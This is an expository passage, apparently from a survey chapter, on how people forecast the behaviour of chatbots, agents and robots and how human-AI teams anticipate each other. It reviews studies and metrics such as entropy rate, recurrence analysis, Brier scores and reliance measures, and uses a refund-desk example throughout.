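Someone who sets up a chatbot has to anticipate its behaviour before it has answered anything. In Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn's *Neural Transparency* (2025), 80 people wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions for a chatbot, to make it give emotional support. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. Before chatting with it, they rated from 0 to 10 how strongly it would show eight traits, such as sycophancy, whose opposite was honesty.

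The experimenters compared these ratings with scores from inside the model. For each trait, they collected responses that showed the trait and responses that showed its opposite. They averaged the model's internal activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a direction $\mathbf{b}$ in the space of activations. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the activation at the last token of a participant's prompt, the trait score is the length of $\mathbf{a}$ along that direction:

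$$s=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}.$$

After rescaling, they treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits, giving 16 traits. They dropped "toxic" because no prompt activated it. Participants misjudged 11 of the remaining 15. The effect sizes below are Cohen's $d$, calculated here as the average gap between rating and score divided by the standard deviation of the gaps.

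| Overestimated | $d$ | Underestimated | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 1.19 | Serious | 1.82 |
| Casual | 1.06 | Sycophantic | 0.42 |
| Honest | 1.06 | Formal | 0.35 |
| Funny | 1.04 | | |
| Factual | 0.98 | | |
| Empathetic | 0.74 | | |

Values above 0.8 are usually considered large. Karny and colleagues interpret the pattern as optimism, because people expected more of the good traits and less sycophancy than the scores showed.

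The ratings rose and fell with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. So participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, but misjudged how much. How large those errors appear depends on how the experimenters matched two unrelated scales. A score of 1 meant the most extreme value they could get from artificial prompts, while participants decided for themselves what a rating of 10 meant. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made the forecasts look more extreme than they were.

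The scores are also only a stand-in for behaviour. Karny and colleagues checked them against prompts that another model had written to express each trait at five levels. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the eight traits, but only 34% for hallucination. They did not check the scores against what the participants' chatbots wrote, so a chatbot could have been as honest in conversation as its author expected even if the score from its activations did not match.

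About half of the participants saw a chart of the scores before they chatted. Afterwards they reported more trust in the chatbot than the other group did, 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale ($d=0.46$, $p=0.042$). This was one of ten such comparisons, and the *change* in trust over the session did not differ between the groups, so the result is only weak evidence that the chart raised trust. The chart made no detectable difference to how well people thought they could predict unintended behaviour. We can't tell whether it improved their actual forecasts, because they rated the traits only once, before the chart appeared.

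### Generalizing from one answer to the next

The refund clerk bases her expectations of the agent mostly on past cases. If she sees it settle a complicated cross-border return, she may assume it can handle a simple exchange. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step from one case to another the human generalization function. They point out that it can make a more capable model do worse in use. An agent that handles only small refunds will cause few errors if the clerk learns its limits. An agent that also handles cross-border returns but fails at exchanges may cause many more, because she will trust it with exchanges.

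To study these inferences, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how one had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They then trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey to predict when people would change their estimate, and it reached an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted that people are more likely to change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than after seeing a right one (32%).

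They then used BERT's estimates in place of people's to score eight models. If $b$ is the estimated belief that a model will be right, and $y$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, each case earns

$$y\,b+\alpha(1-y)(1-b),$$

and they divide the total by the highest possible total. The weight $\alpha$ reflects how costly mistakes are. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when her belief exceeds $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha=1$ means a threshold of 50% and $\alpha=99$ means 99%. GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the lowest at 99%, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models when the stakes are high.

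The reversal is much smaller than that conclusion suggests. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is roughly 1 minus people's average belief that the model would answer those questions correctly. The scores therefore imply an average belief of about 62% for GPT-4 and 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model that had the highest score. Vafa and colleagues estimated these figures from 500 pairs of questions, so the one-point difference could be noise. The result also depends on BERT's imitation of people who did not know which model they were judging. The more robust finding is that people expected both models to succeed on most of the questions they failed.

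### Easy for people, hard for the system

People also use their own sense of a task's difficulty to predict whether a system will get it right. A clerk who finds a request trivial will probably not check the answer closely. In another 2024 paper, *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, published in *Nature*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that questions that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger and more heavily trained models had no range of easy questions on which a user could count on them never to fail. Universitat Politècnica de València's announcement, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, describes this as a mismatch between the models' performance and people's perception of difficulty.

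The models in that study are now old, but the researchers later collected dozens of similar failures from newer ones, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and a list of failures doesn't show how often the models fail. A more systematic retest from Google DeepMind, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), generated simple problems in counting, logic and travel planning, with adjustable length and other settings. Models that reason at length before answering still failed consistently on them. Some of these failures involve long texts, though, and counting the words in a long document is simple for a person but slow and error-prone.

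The same study included well-known puzzles that the researchers had made trivial, and found that models did not necessarily answer the easier versions better. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) also changed familiar puzzles slightly, and more often than not the models did not adapt their reasoning. A newcomer would not expect a system that solves hard mathematics to fail at a puzzle a person can solve instantly. But someone who knows about this tendency can sometimes predict the failure, and even the wrong answer, by recognising the original puzzle. These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and later models may no longer fail in this way.

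More reasoning may weaken the link between human and machine difficulty. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition mathematics problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. They trained a simple model, called a probe, on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations before it began to answer, to predict how often it would solve each problem. The correlation between the problems' difficulty for students and their predicted difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at the lowest reasoning effort to about 0.45 at the highest.

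Part of this drop may come from the probe, whose correlation with the model's actual success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as effort increased. The model also solves more problems when it reasons longer, which leaves fewer failures to predict. At every level of effort, though, the probe predicted the model's failures better than how difficult the problems were for students did. A user who relies on her own sense of what is hard therefore misses information that exists inside the model.

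### Forecasting the next moves

When the system is a robot or software agent, people often have to predict a sequence of actions. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) built ten agents that moved around a small grid with coloured blocks. Each followed a fixed script, such as patrolling the walls clockwise or carrying a green block to a corner. People watched the first 20 moves of a run and predicted the next five, with six possible actions at each step. In a separate study, 25 people made the same kind of prediction about human players who had been asked to act out the scripts.

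The researchers compared people with a forecasting program, ROTE. ROTE uses a language model to write many short programs that might explain the moves so far, then gives more weight to those that fit. If a candidate program is assumed to be right about each move 90% of the time, the other five actions share the remaining 10%, or 2% each. A single move that one candidate predicted and another did not then multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 45.

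ROTE's accuracy over several steps was about 52% for the scripted agents and 33% for the human players, while random guessing would give 17%. For the scripted agents, ROTE did not do significantly worse than people. This does not prove that the two are equally good, and Jha and colleagues had made the task easier for people by first showing them three other runs by the same agent and asking them to predict only five moves, so that they would not tire. The standard test for the programs required predictions further ahead. When predicting human players, people did better on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, and ROTE did better on some repetitive patterns. A program's score is therefore a poor guide to how well people can anticipate a particular agent, even when the averages are similar.

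An agent can also move in ways that make it easier to anticipate. Roboticists distinguish *predictable* motion, which matches what an observer expects when she knows the goal, from *legible* motion, which lets her work out the goal early. In symbols, if $G$ is the goal, $\xi$ is the whole path and $\xi_t$ is the part she has seen so far, a predictable path has a high $P(\xi\mid G)$ and a legible path has a high $P(G\mid \xi_t)$ from an early stage. Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of probability:

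$$P(G\mid\xi_t)=\frac{P(\xi_t\mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'}P(\xi_t\mid G')\,P(G')}.$$

Imagine a robot arm in the shop's warehouse that reaches for one of two parcels lying side by side. A worker thinks both are equally likely targets and expects the following:

| Start of the movement | Chance if the target is the right parcel | Chance if the target is the left parcel | Chance that the target is the right parcel, given this start |
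|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Swings to the right | 19% | 1% | 95% |
| Swings to the left | 1% | 19% | 5% |

If the worker knows that the arm is going for the parcel on the right, she expects the straight start. If she doesn't know, she can't infer the target from that start, while an exaggerated swing to the right makes the target almost certain. Tuning the arm to score well on one measure can therefore make it score worse on the other. Which measure to favor depends on whether the people nearby usually know what the arm is about to do.

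In another test, an observer sees the goal and the first few steps of a plan and predicts the rest. Suppose a robot has to collect three parcels spaced equally along an aisle. If it starts at one end, an observer who expects a short route can easily guess the order of the other two, but if it starts in the middle, both remaining orders are equally short and she will be right half the time. A planner can choose first steps that make the rest obvious, though the route may be longer. The score depends on how many steps the observer has seen, so an evaluator has to report that number with it.

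### Expertise, practice and workload

The students who predicted GPT-4 used language models regularly, and most of the people who judged exam answers lacked the expertise to answer the questions themselves. A clerk who has worked at the same desk for two years differs from both groups, so her scores could be quite different.

Practice can change the score within a single test. If a clerk forecasts 60% of proposals correctly on her first day and 85% after a month, an average over the month describes neither a new clerk nor an experienced one. Practice can also lower the score after an update. If a new version of the agent pays requests up to €60 instead of €40, a clerk who relies on the old rule will be wrong about every request between those amounts, while a newcomer might guess some of them correctly. To find out whether the new version is less predictable, an evaluator has to test both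 new and experienced clerks, and repeat the test once the experienced ones have had time to adjust.

Workload is harder to reproduce. Participants in these experiments could concentrate on their forecasts, whereas a clerk with 200 requests in the queue may have a few seconds for each. The shop could test her at work by hiding the agent's proposal on one request in fifty until she has forecast it. But being asked for a forecast would make her stop and think about the agent, so she would probably anticipate those proposals better than the rest.

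## How well teammates anticipate each other

The clerk at the refund desk plans her work around what she expects the agent to do, so her wrong predictions can affect the team's work, unlike those of an outside observer. If she wrongly expects the agent to compare each customer's photo with the catalogue, she will skip that step herself and nobody will check the photo.

Mutual predictability is how well the members of a team can forecast each other's next actions. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, list it as one of four requirements for joint work. The other three are an agreement to work together, the ability to redirect one another, and common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions the members share. They argue that people whose tasks depend on each other can plan their own actions only if they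 can accurately predict what the others will do. Skilled teams learn to do this by working together for a long time, while bureaucracies with high staff turnover use written procedures instead.

### Prediction in both directions

Klein and colleagues argue that a machine teammate has to be reasonably predictable and reasonably able to predict the people it works with. Their example of an unpredictable machine is the flight management system of a commercial jet, which often left pilots wondering what it was doing and what it would do next. People can often anticipate a colleague by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, but this seldom works with a machine. On predicting people, they wrote that few existing agents could read signals from their operators with any real understanding.

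The two directions can conflict. Klein and colleagues warn that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable, and that operators may then be reluctant to adapt their own behaviour. Suppose the refund agent learns that the clerk overrules every refusal under €10, and starts paying those requests. It has predicted her correctly, but she is used to looking for those refusals and still expects them. If the agent keeps adjusting, she may never form expectations that last.

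An evaluator therefore needs two scores, one for the clerk's forecasts of the agent and one for the agent's forecasts of the clerk. Stopping the team to ask for forecasts disturbs its work, so researchers also look for signs of mutual predictability in logs of what the members did. They also have a theoretical reason to use logs. The National Academies' *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making* points out that each person in a large, dispersed team sees only part of the situation, and it describes as promising the view that a team's thinking lies in the interactions between members, not in knowledge they all share.

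### The entropy rate of a sequence

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, and it is 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The entropy rate applies the idea to a sequence. It is the average uncertainty about the next step for someone who knows the current one:

$$H=-\sum_s \mu(s)\sum_{s'}T(s,s')\log_2 T(s,s').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the share of time that the team spends in state $s$, and $T(s,s')$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next. If a sequence has two possible actions and repeats the last one 90% of the time, its entropy rate is

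$$-(0.9\log_2 0.9+0.1\log_2 0.1)\approx 0.47\text{ bits per step.}$$

Both actions are equally common in this sequence, as heads and tails are in coin tosses. A count of actions would not distinguish the two, but the entropy rate does, because it takes the order into account. It also equals the lowest average log loss that a forecaster can reach if she knows all the transition probabilities and sees only the current state. (With natural logarithms, as in the earlier coin example, 0.47 bits becomes 0.33.)

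*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) compared two ways of training a person and a robot together, using the entropy rate to measure the robot's uncertainty about the person's next action. The person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was placed, while others preferred to place all three first. Thirty-six people trained with a virtual robot over three rounds. One group swapped roles with it (cross-training), and the other rewarded or penalised its actions. By the last round, the entropy rate had fallen further in the cross-training group ($p=0.04$).

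This entropy rate measures only the robot's uncertainty about the person, because the transition probabilities come from the robot's model of the person. Nikolaidis and Shah also asked people after the training what the robot should do at each stage, which comes closer to measuring how well people anticipate the robot. The robot's plan matched 96% of these answers in the cross-training group and 75% in the other group.

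The robot's model starts from a prior and updates it with counts of the person's actions, so the entropy rate also depends on how much the robot has observed. Suppose the prior is equivalent to one observation of each of two options, and the person then makes the same choice three times. The model gives that choice a probability of 4/5, so the entropy is 0.72 bits even though the person chose the same option every time.

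The calculation also counts only the states on the person's preferred route. In *Human-Robot Collaboration in Manufacturing*, Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues describe a participant who placed the screws in the same order in every round, but whose robot learned to drill the first screw promptly and then wait until all the others were in place. The entropy rate fell in each round even though the robot had learned the wrong routine, but less steeply than for a participant whose robot had learned the right one, because the team rarely reached the states that count. When another participant reversed the order of the screws in the second round, the entropy rate barely changed, for much the same reason. The advantage of cross-training may therefore come partly from the robot learning its own job better, rather than from people becoming easier to predict.

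The comparison between the groups also left out eight of the 36 participants because they had changed their preference. A robot in a factory has to work with people who change their minds, and they will be the hardest for it to anticipate.

A sudden rise in the entropy rate may still be a useful warning. One participant unknowingly switched from one order to another during the real task, and the entropy rate rose sharply. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a robot could respond to such a rise by slowing down or keeping a wider distance. But they had only six cases of inconsistent behaviour or failed learning, too few for a statistical test.

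### Forecasting one member from the others

A more direct method is to train a model to forecast one member's next action from data about the rest of the team. Qin, Lee and colleagues did this with all-human teams of three in *Physiologically-Informed Predictability of a Teammate's Future Actions Forecasts Team Performance* (2025). Each team steered a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One pilot controlled left and right, another up and down, and the third speed, and each looked out of a different window.

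The model received one second of the spacecraft's path, together with physiological and behavioural data from two of the pilots, such as brain activity and controller inputs. It predicted the third pilot's controller inputs for the next half-second, just before the craft reached a ring. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual inputs, averaged over the three pilots. More predictable teams passed more rings (a regression coefficient of 3.20, $p<0.001$).

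This analysis covered only ten teams, and the result has several possible explanations. A skilled pilot steers towards the next ring, so the path alone may reveal what he is about to do, and skill would then raise both predictability and performance. Better teams also passed more rings, which gave the model more examples to learn from. The model's success also doesn't show that the pilots anticipated each other, since none of them could see a teammate's brain activity. Practice raised the teams' performance over three sessions but did not detectably change their predictability, so they probably learned something other than how to be more predictable.

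The method would suit the refund desk, where the log already holds both members' actions. The shop could train one model to forecast the clerk's decision from the request and her own past decisions, and a second that also uses the agent's proposal and justification. If the first has a Brier score of 0.09 and the second 0.06, adding the agent's data reduces the error by a third, a share called the skill score. A second pair of models would forecast the agent's actions with and without data on the clerk. The comparison also deals with the problem of the spacecraft's path, because both models in a pair use the same information about the task.

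### Repeated stretches of behaviour

Recurrence analysis measures how often a team repeats stretches of its earlier behaviour. Demir, Gorman and Cooke are among the researchers who have used it on human-autonomy teams, which combine people with an autonomous agent. The analyst gives each event a code, writes the codes down in order, and compares every event with every later one. Two events with the same code count as a match. The *recurrence rate* is the share of pairs that match, and *determinism* is the share of matches that belong to a repeated stretch of some minimum length, here two events. (Determinism in software means something different.)

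Suppose the refund desk's log contains three kinds of event: the agent proposes (P), the clerk looks up the order (L) and the clerk decides (D). Here are two possible mornings with three of each:

| Order of events | Recurrence rate | Determinism |
|---|---|---|
| P L D P L D P L D | 9 of 36 pairs | 9 of 9 matches |
| P P L D D L P D L | 9 of 36 pairs | 2 of 9 matches |

On the first morning, the clerk and agent repeat one routine three times. On the second, they jump between open requests, and the only sequence that recurs is a decision followed by a look-up. The entropy rate above takes into account only the previous step, whereas recurrence analysis can detect routines of any length.

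Determinism can be high by chance when there are few codes. In a random sequence of two equally common codes, about 75% of matches will fall in a repeated stretch of two or more, because each match has two neighbours and each neighbour also matches half the time. With ten equally common codes, the figure is 19%. An analyst can allow for this by shuffling the team's events many times and comparing the real score with the scores from the shuffled sequences.

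Like the always-wrong refund agent, a desk that skips the fraud check on every request can score perfectly on both determinism and entropy rate.

### Whether predictable teams do better

In the drilling experiment, cross-training helped people and robots work together more smoothly on the real task. Nikolaidis and Shah compared 20 participants who preferred the same strategy. Those who had cross-trained moved at the same time as the robot for an average of 5.4 seconds, against 3.2 for the others, and waited for it for 7.2 seconds, against 10.2. The paper reports this as 41% less waiting, but the averages give 29%. Some people waited because they weren't sure what the robot would do next, which directly supports Klein and colleagues' argument, but others waited because the robot had not learned their preference. Nikolaidis and Shah did not compare completion times, so the experiment doesn't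 show whether the smoother teams were also faster.

Predictability differs from synchrony, which is how closely members' actions or bodily signals move together. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which teams with more synchronised behaviour did worse. In their own data, teams whose controller inputs moved together also tended to pass fewer rings, but the association was not significant ($p=0.072$). Three pilots with different controls should often do different things, so a team can divide the work in a way that makes everyone easy to anticipate without any synchrony.

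A team that sticks to its routine when conditions change is also likely to do badly. The National Academies warn that rigid automation can break down suddenly when demands on it become too high, and note that successful troubleshooting is often flexible. But flexible behaviour can be predictable to a teammate who knows what triggers it, as with the clerk who checked foreign-currency orders only in the mornings. Her habit would raise an entropy rate calculated without the time of day, making the team look less predictable.

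### Variety and ratings in Hanabi

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) looks for properties of AI players that predict how people rate them as partners. The study used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one or give a limited hint. The researchers first measured the AI players in games with each other. Then 241 people each played with two of eight AI players and rated them on six statements about teamwork, including "The bot is predictable".

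The table shows how strongly four measures correlated with the total rating.

| Measure | All eight AI players | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of single actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Entropy of pairs of action and response | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Information that one action gives about the partner's next (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Score of the human-AI team | 0.35 | 0.20 |

One of the eight players chose its moves at random, and it had the highest action entropy and the lowest rating. With it included, the correlation between action entropy and rating was slightly negative and not significant ($p=0.060$). Among the other seven, players with more varied actions received higher ratings.

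The entropy measure counts how often each of 20 actions occurs and ignores order and circumstances, so this result doesn't show that people prefer unpredictable partners. A player that strictly alternates between two moves has the highest entropy that two moves allow, although anyone can predict its next move. A good Hanabi player plays a card when it is safe and gives a hint when it is not, so its actions vary with the state of the game, but an experienced partner can follow them. Siu and colleagues interpret the entropy as a measure of diversity, and they expect people to prefer a repetitive partner in other tasks, such as manufacturing.

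The correlation is also based on few data points. The study had 241 participants, but each AI player has a single average entropy, so excluding the random player leaves only seven values. The three highest belong to players trained with versions of off-belief learning, which also received some of the best ratings. Any other quality these three share could explain the correlation.

The third measure in the table comes closest to mutual predictability. It is the mutual information between one player's action $A$ and the partner's next action $B$, or how much knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$:

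$$I(A;B)=H(B)-H(B\mid A).$$

Siu and colleagues expected ratings to peak at a middle value and fitted a curve of that shape. Players whose actions were tied most closely to their partners' last moves got lower ratings. The researchers suggest these players coordinated in ways people could not understand. If so, two AI players can be highly predictable to each other while a human partner can't follow either of them. A score from AI-only games would then not apply to a human-machine team.

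Rare surprises also add little to entropy. Every AI player except the random one discarded a card it knew it could play in at most 0.5% of its moves. A move that rare adds only about 0.04 bits to the entropy. But on the line that Siu and colleagues fitted, a rise in this mistake from 0% to 0.5% of moves corresponds to a difference of about 4.5 points on a 35-point scale. This estimate is also based on seven players.

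### Choosing the partner's behaviour

People can also make a partner more predictable by telling it what to do. Klein and colleagues expected explicit limits on an agent's actions to make it more predictable. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tested a related idea in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where a person and an AI partner cook and deliver soup. They trained the partner to respond to settings that encouraged or discouraged tasks such as putting onions in the pot. Each of 116 people played with three versions of the partner: one whose settings they chose, one with fixed settings they could see, and one with hidden settings.

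On a 21-step scale, people rated the partner as more predictable when they could see its settings than when the settings were hidden, by 2.1 points if they controlled the settings and 1.8 if the settings were fixed. When McDonald and Gonzalez compared only the two visible versions, adjusting for how closely the partner seemed to follow its settings, the difference in predictability was almost zero. Knowing the settings, rather than choosing them, therefore probably made the partner seem predictable. Choosing the settings did make the partner seem more effective and more enjoyable to work with, and people were most likely to pick that version for a final round.

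In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one task and discourage the other, even when another setting had scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some points for a predictable partner. It could also be an ordinary division of labour, with one player doing the onions and the other the dishes. The study measured predictability only through ratings. Testing whether control helps people anticipate their partner would require asking them to forecast its next move.

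### Codes, time steps and games

All the measures based on logs depend on how the analyst describes the actions. Suppose the agent and the clerk take turns, the agent proposes to pay half of the requests, and the clerk overrules 10% of its proposals, all in random order. The same log gives three different entropy rates:

| What the codes record | Entropy rate (bits per step) |
|---|---|
| Who acted | 0 |
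| Who acted, and whether the clerk accepted or overruled | 0.23 |
| The above, and whether the agent proposed to pay or refuse | 0.73 |

The entropy per step also depends on how long each time step is. If the analyst records the desk's state every second instead of at every event, most steps repeat the one before, and the entropy per step falls. In the spacecraft study, the pilots averaged only about 0.3 controller actions in the half-second that the model had to predict. An evaluator comparing two teams has to use the same codes and time steps for both.

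*TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) shows how such choices shape a result. The researchers analysed what 111 teams of three people said during simulated rescue missions in the video game Minecraft, some with an AI adviser and some without. Software sorted the conversations into eight types. The researchers then divided each mission into tenths and calculated how often one type followed another. No type followed itself more than 90% of the time, which they read as evidence that teams stay flexible throughout. But most teams first changed type between 10% and 20% of the way through, about when the compulsory two-minute planning phase ended. Anyone who knew the schedule could have predicted that change, but the model counts it as part of the teams' own variability.

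Most of this evidence comes from games and simulators, and even the drilling robot was trained in a virtual workshop. The measures are easy to calculate in games because the rules are fixed and every move is recorded. Hanabi also forbids conversation. At a real refund desk, however, the clerk might ask a colleague about a strange request before overruling the agent, and the log would record only a pause and her decision.

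## How far the team's joint result can be forecast

A clerk and an agent can anticipate each other well and still refuse a valid claim. The customer receives only the desk's final decision, so the shop also needs to forecast that decision. It might test the agent and the clerk separately and multiply the results.

Suppose the agent is wrong on 10% of requests. To test the clerk, the shop reverses some of the agent's correct proposals in her queue, and she catches 80% of these planted errors. Multiplying the agent's 10% error rate by the 20% she misses gives a forecast of 2% wrong final decisions. But if she catches only 40% of the agent's real errors, 6% of final decisions will be wrong.

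### Errors that the clerk and the agent share

The gap arises because the same requests can mislead both of them. A forged receipt, for example, might fool the clerk as easily as the agent. Imagine that she decides 1,000 requests on her own before she sees any proposals:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk right on her own | 720 | 40 |
| Clerk wrong on her own | 180 | 60 |

She is right on 720 of the 900 requests the agent gets right, so she recognises 80% of the errors the shop plants among them. She is right on only 40 of the 100 requests the agent gets wrong.

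For a pay-or-refuse decision, the joint error rate is

$$P(\text{team wrong})=P(\text{agent wrong})\,P(\text{clerk accepts}\mid\text{agent wrong})+P(\text{agent right})\,P(\text{clerk overrules}\mid\text{agent right}).$$

The shop cannot estimate the last probability from the planted errors. If the clerk also overrules 5% of the agent's correct proposals, she adds $0.9\times 0.05=4.5$ percentage points of error. The total error rate is then 10.5%, slightly higher than if the agent decided alone.

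These conditional probabilities can't be calculated from overall accuracy alone. The agent is right on 90% of requests and the clerk on 76%. If they were never wrong on the same request, the desk's accuracy could range from 66%, if the clerk always chose the wrong answer when the two disagreed, to 100%, if she always chose the right one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a related theorem by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining a person's answers with an AI's generally can't beat the better of the two if it uses only their overall accuracy.

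### Scoring a forecast of the final decision

A more direct method is to forecast the desk's decisions and have an auditor check a random sample of them. The Brier score of these forecasts depends on what the forecaster knows.

The agent described earlier gets only the foreign-currency orders wrong, which are a tenth of the total. A careful clerk catches 80% of these errors and misses the rest at random, while a trusting clerk catches none. If the two clerks split the requests equally at random, the desk is again wrong on 6% of them.

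| What the forecaster knows | Best expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| The desk's overall error rate | 0.0564 |
| The error rate of the clerk on duty | 0.0548 |
| The clerk on duty and the order's currency | 0.0080 |

The same numbers show where the variation in results comes from. Let $Y$ be 1 if the final decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, $o$ the operator (the clerk) and $c$ the case (the request). Then

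$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y\mid o]\big)}_{\text{between operators}}+\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(E[Y\mid o,c]\mid o)\big]}_{\text{between cases}}+\underbrace{E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid o,c)\big]}_{\text{within the same operator}}.$$

The shares are 3%, 83% and 14%. The 3% is also the skill score of a forecaster who learns who is on duty. The 14% comes from the careful clerk deciding differently on the same kind of order, so it remains even when the forecaster knows the clerk and the currency. To measure that part on real requests, the shop would have to give a clerk the same request more than once, far enough apart that she has forgotten it.

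The trusting clerk lets through five times as many errors as the careful clerk, although which clerk is on duty explains only 3% of the variance in whether a decision is right. The choice of clerk matters little for a single decision, because at least 90% of decisions are right with either one. But if each clerk handles 1,000 requests in a month, the careful clerk will make about 20 wrong decisions and the trusting clerk about 100, with standard deviations of only 4 and 9. A manager who forecasts 60 for each will be off by about 40 both times. An evaluator who reports variance shares therefore has to say whether the forecast is for one decision or a total.

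### Who gains from AI help

The team's result would be easier to forecast if a clerk's years in the job showed whether she was careful or trusting. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea with 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. The radiologists estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The error was the distance between their estimate and a reference probability on a 100-point scale, and the AI's effect was the reduction in that error.

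The AI's effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point reduction, with an average reduction of less than 0.1 points. Without the AI, their errors ranged from 6.1 to 14.2 points, so they differed far more in skill than in how the AI affected them.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which radiologists would gain from the AI, using their years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology, and previous use of AI tools. The half predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points on average, and the half predicted to gain more improved by 0.07. A perfect predictor would have separated the two halves by 0.83 points. Each average has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so experience could still make a modest difference, but a hospital couldn't rely on it to choose who should get the AI.

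Unaided skill didn't reliably predict the gain either. It seemed to when the researchers measured both on the same cases, because someone who does badly on a case by chance will usually do better next time, with or without help. When they measured skill and gain on separate cases, they found no significant relationship. But unaided error did predict error with the AI. A hospital can therefore use a radiologist's unaided results to help forecast her results with the AI, even if it can't forecast how much the AI will help her.

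The AI's error mattered more. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference, but grew by 17 when the prediction was off by more than 80. Such large AI errors were very rare, with 371 readings against more than 176,000 in the accurate group, but the radiologists did not reliably recognise them. The AI may make its largest errors on unusual cases, so these averages don't isolate the effect of bad advice.

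A smaller study shows how far a team's result can differ from its AI's. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* covers three radiologists who looked for a bowel obstruction in children's X-rays. The AI alone detected 81.7% of the cases. The radiologists detected 49.7% without it and 47.6% with it, so a forecast that the team would match the AI would have been 34 percentage points too high. But with the AI, the radiologists correctly cleared 93.0% of the children without the obstruction, compared with 77.1% when they worked without it and 81.7% for the AI alone. Most of the radiologists' gain came from one who had raised many false alarms before. Three radiologists are too few to show how common either pattern is.

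### Ability alone and ability with an AI

Working well with an AI may be partly a separate skill. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study in which Riedl and Weidmann estimated a person's ability alone, $\theta$, and ability with an AI, $\kappa$, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. In the simplest form of the theory, a question has difficulty $d$, and the chance of a right answer is

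$$P(\text{right alone})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}},\qquad P(\text{right with AI})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\kappa-d)}}.$$

Someone with $\theta=0$ and $\kappa=1$ has a 50% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 alone and a 73% chance with the AI.

Riedl and Weidmann found that the two abilities are statistically distinct. Separating them improved predictive accuracy by 50.9 on a logarithmic measure, about five times the standard error. People who were better at inferring what others know and think had a higher $\kappa$ but not a higher $\theta$. If the same is true of refund clerks, a shop that tests applicants only while they work alone will miss part of what determines the desk's results. The two abilities can still be correlated, as the radiologists' errors with and without the AI were.

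The study also suggests that people with no skill at inferring others' thoughts gain nothing from the AI, but this is much less certain because the interval around their estimated effect of −0.07 runs from −0.84 to 0.70.

### Following the agent on the right cases

The clerk affects the result only when she accepts or overrules, so researchers also measure her reliance, meaning how often and in which cases she accepts what the AI proposes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people to decide, show them the AI's advice, and let them decide again. They then calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

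$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where she switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where she keeps her own right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Someone who always follows the better answer scores 100% on both relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR). In one experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, RAIR rose to 39% ($p=0.05$), while RSR did not change significantly (69%).

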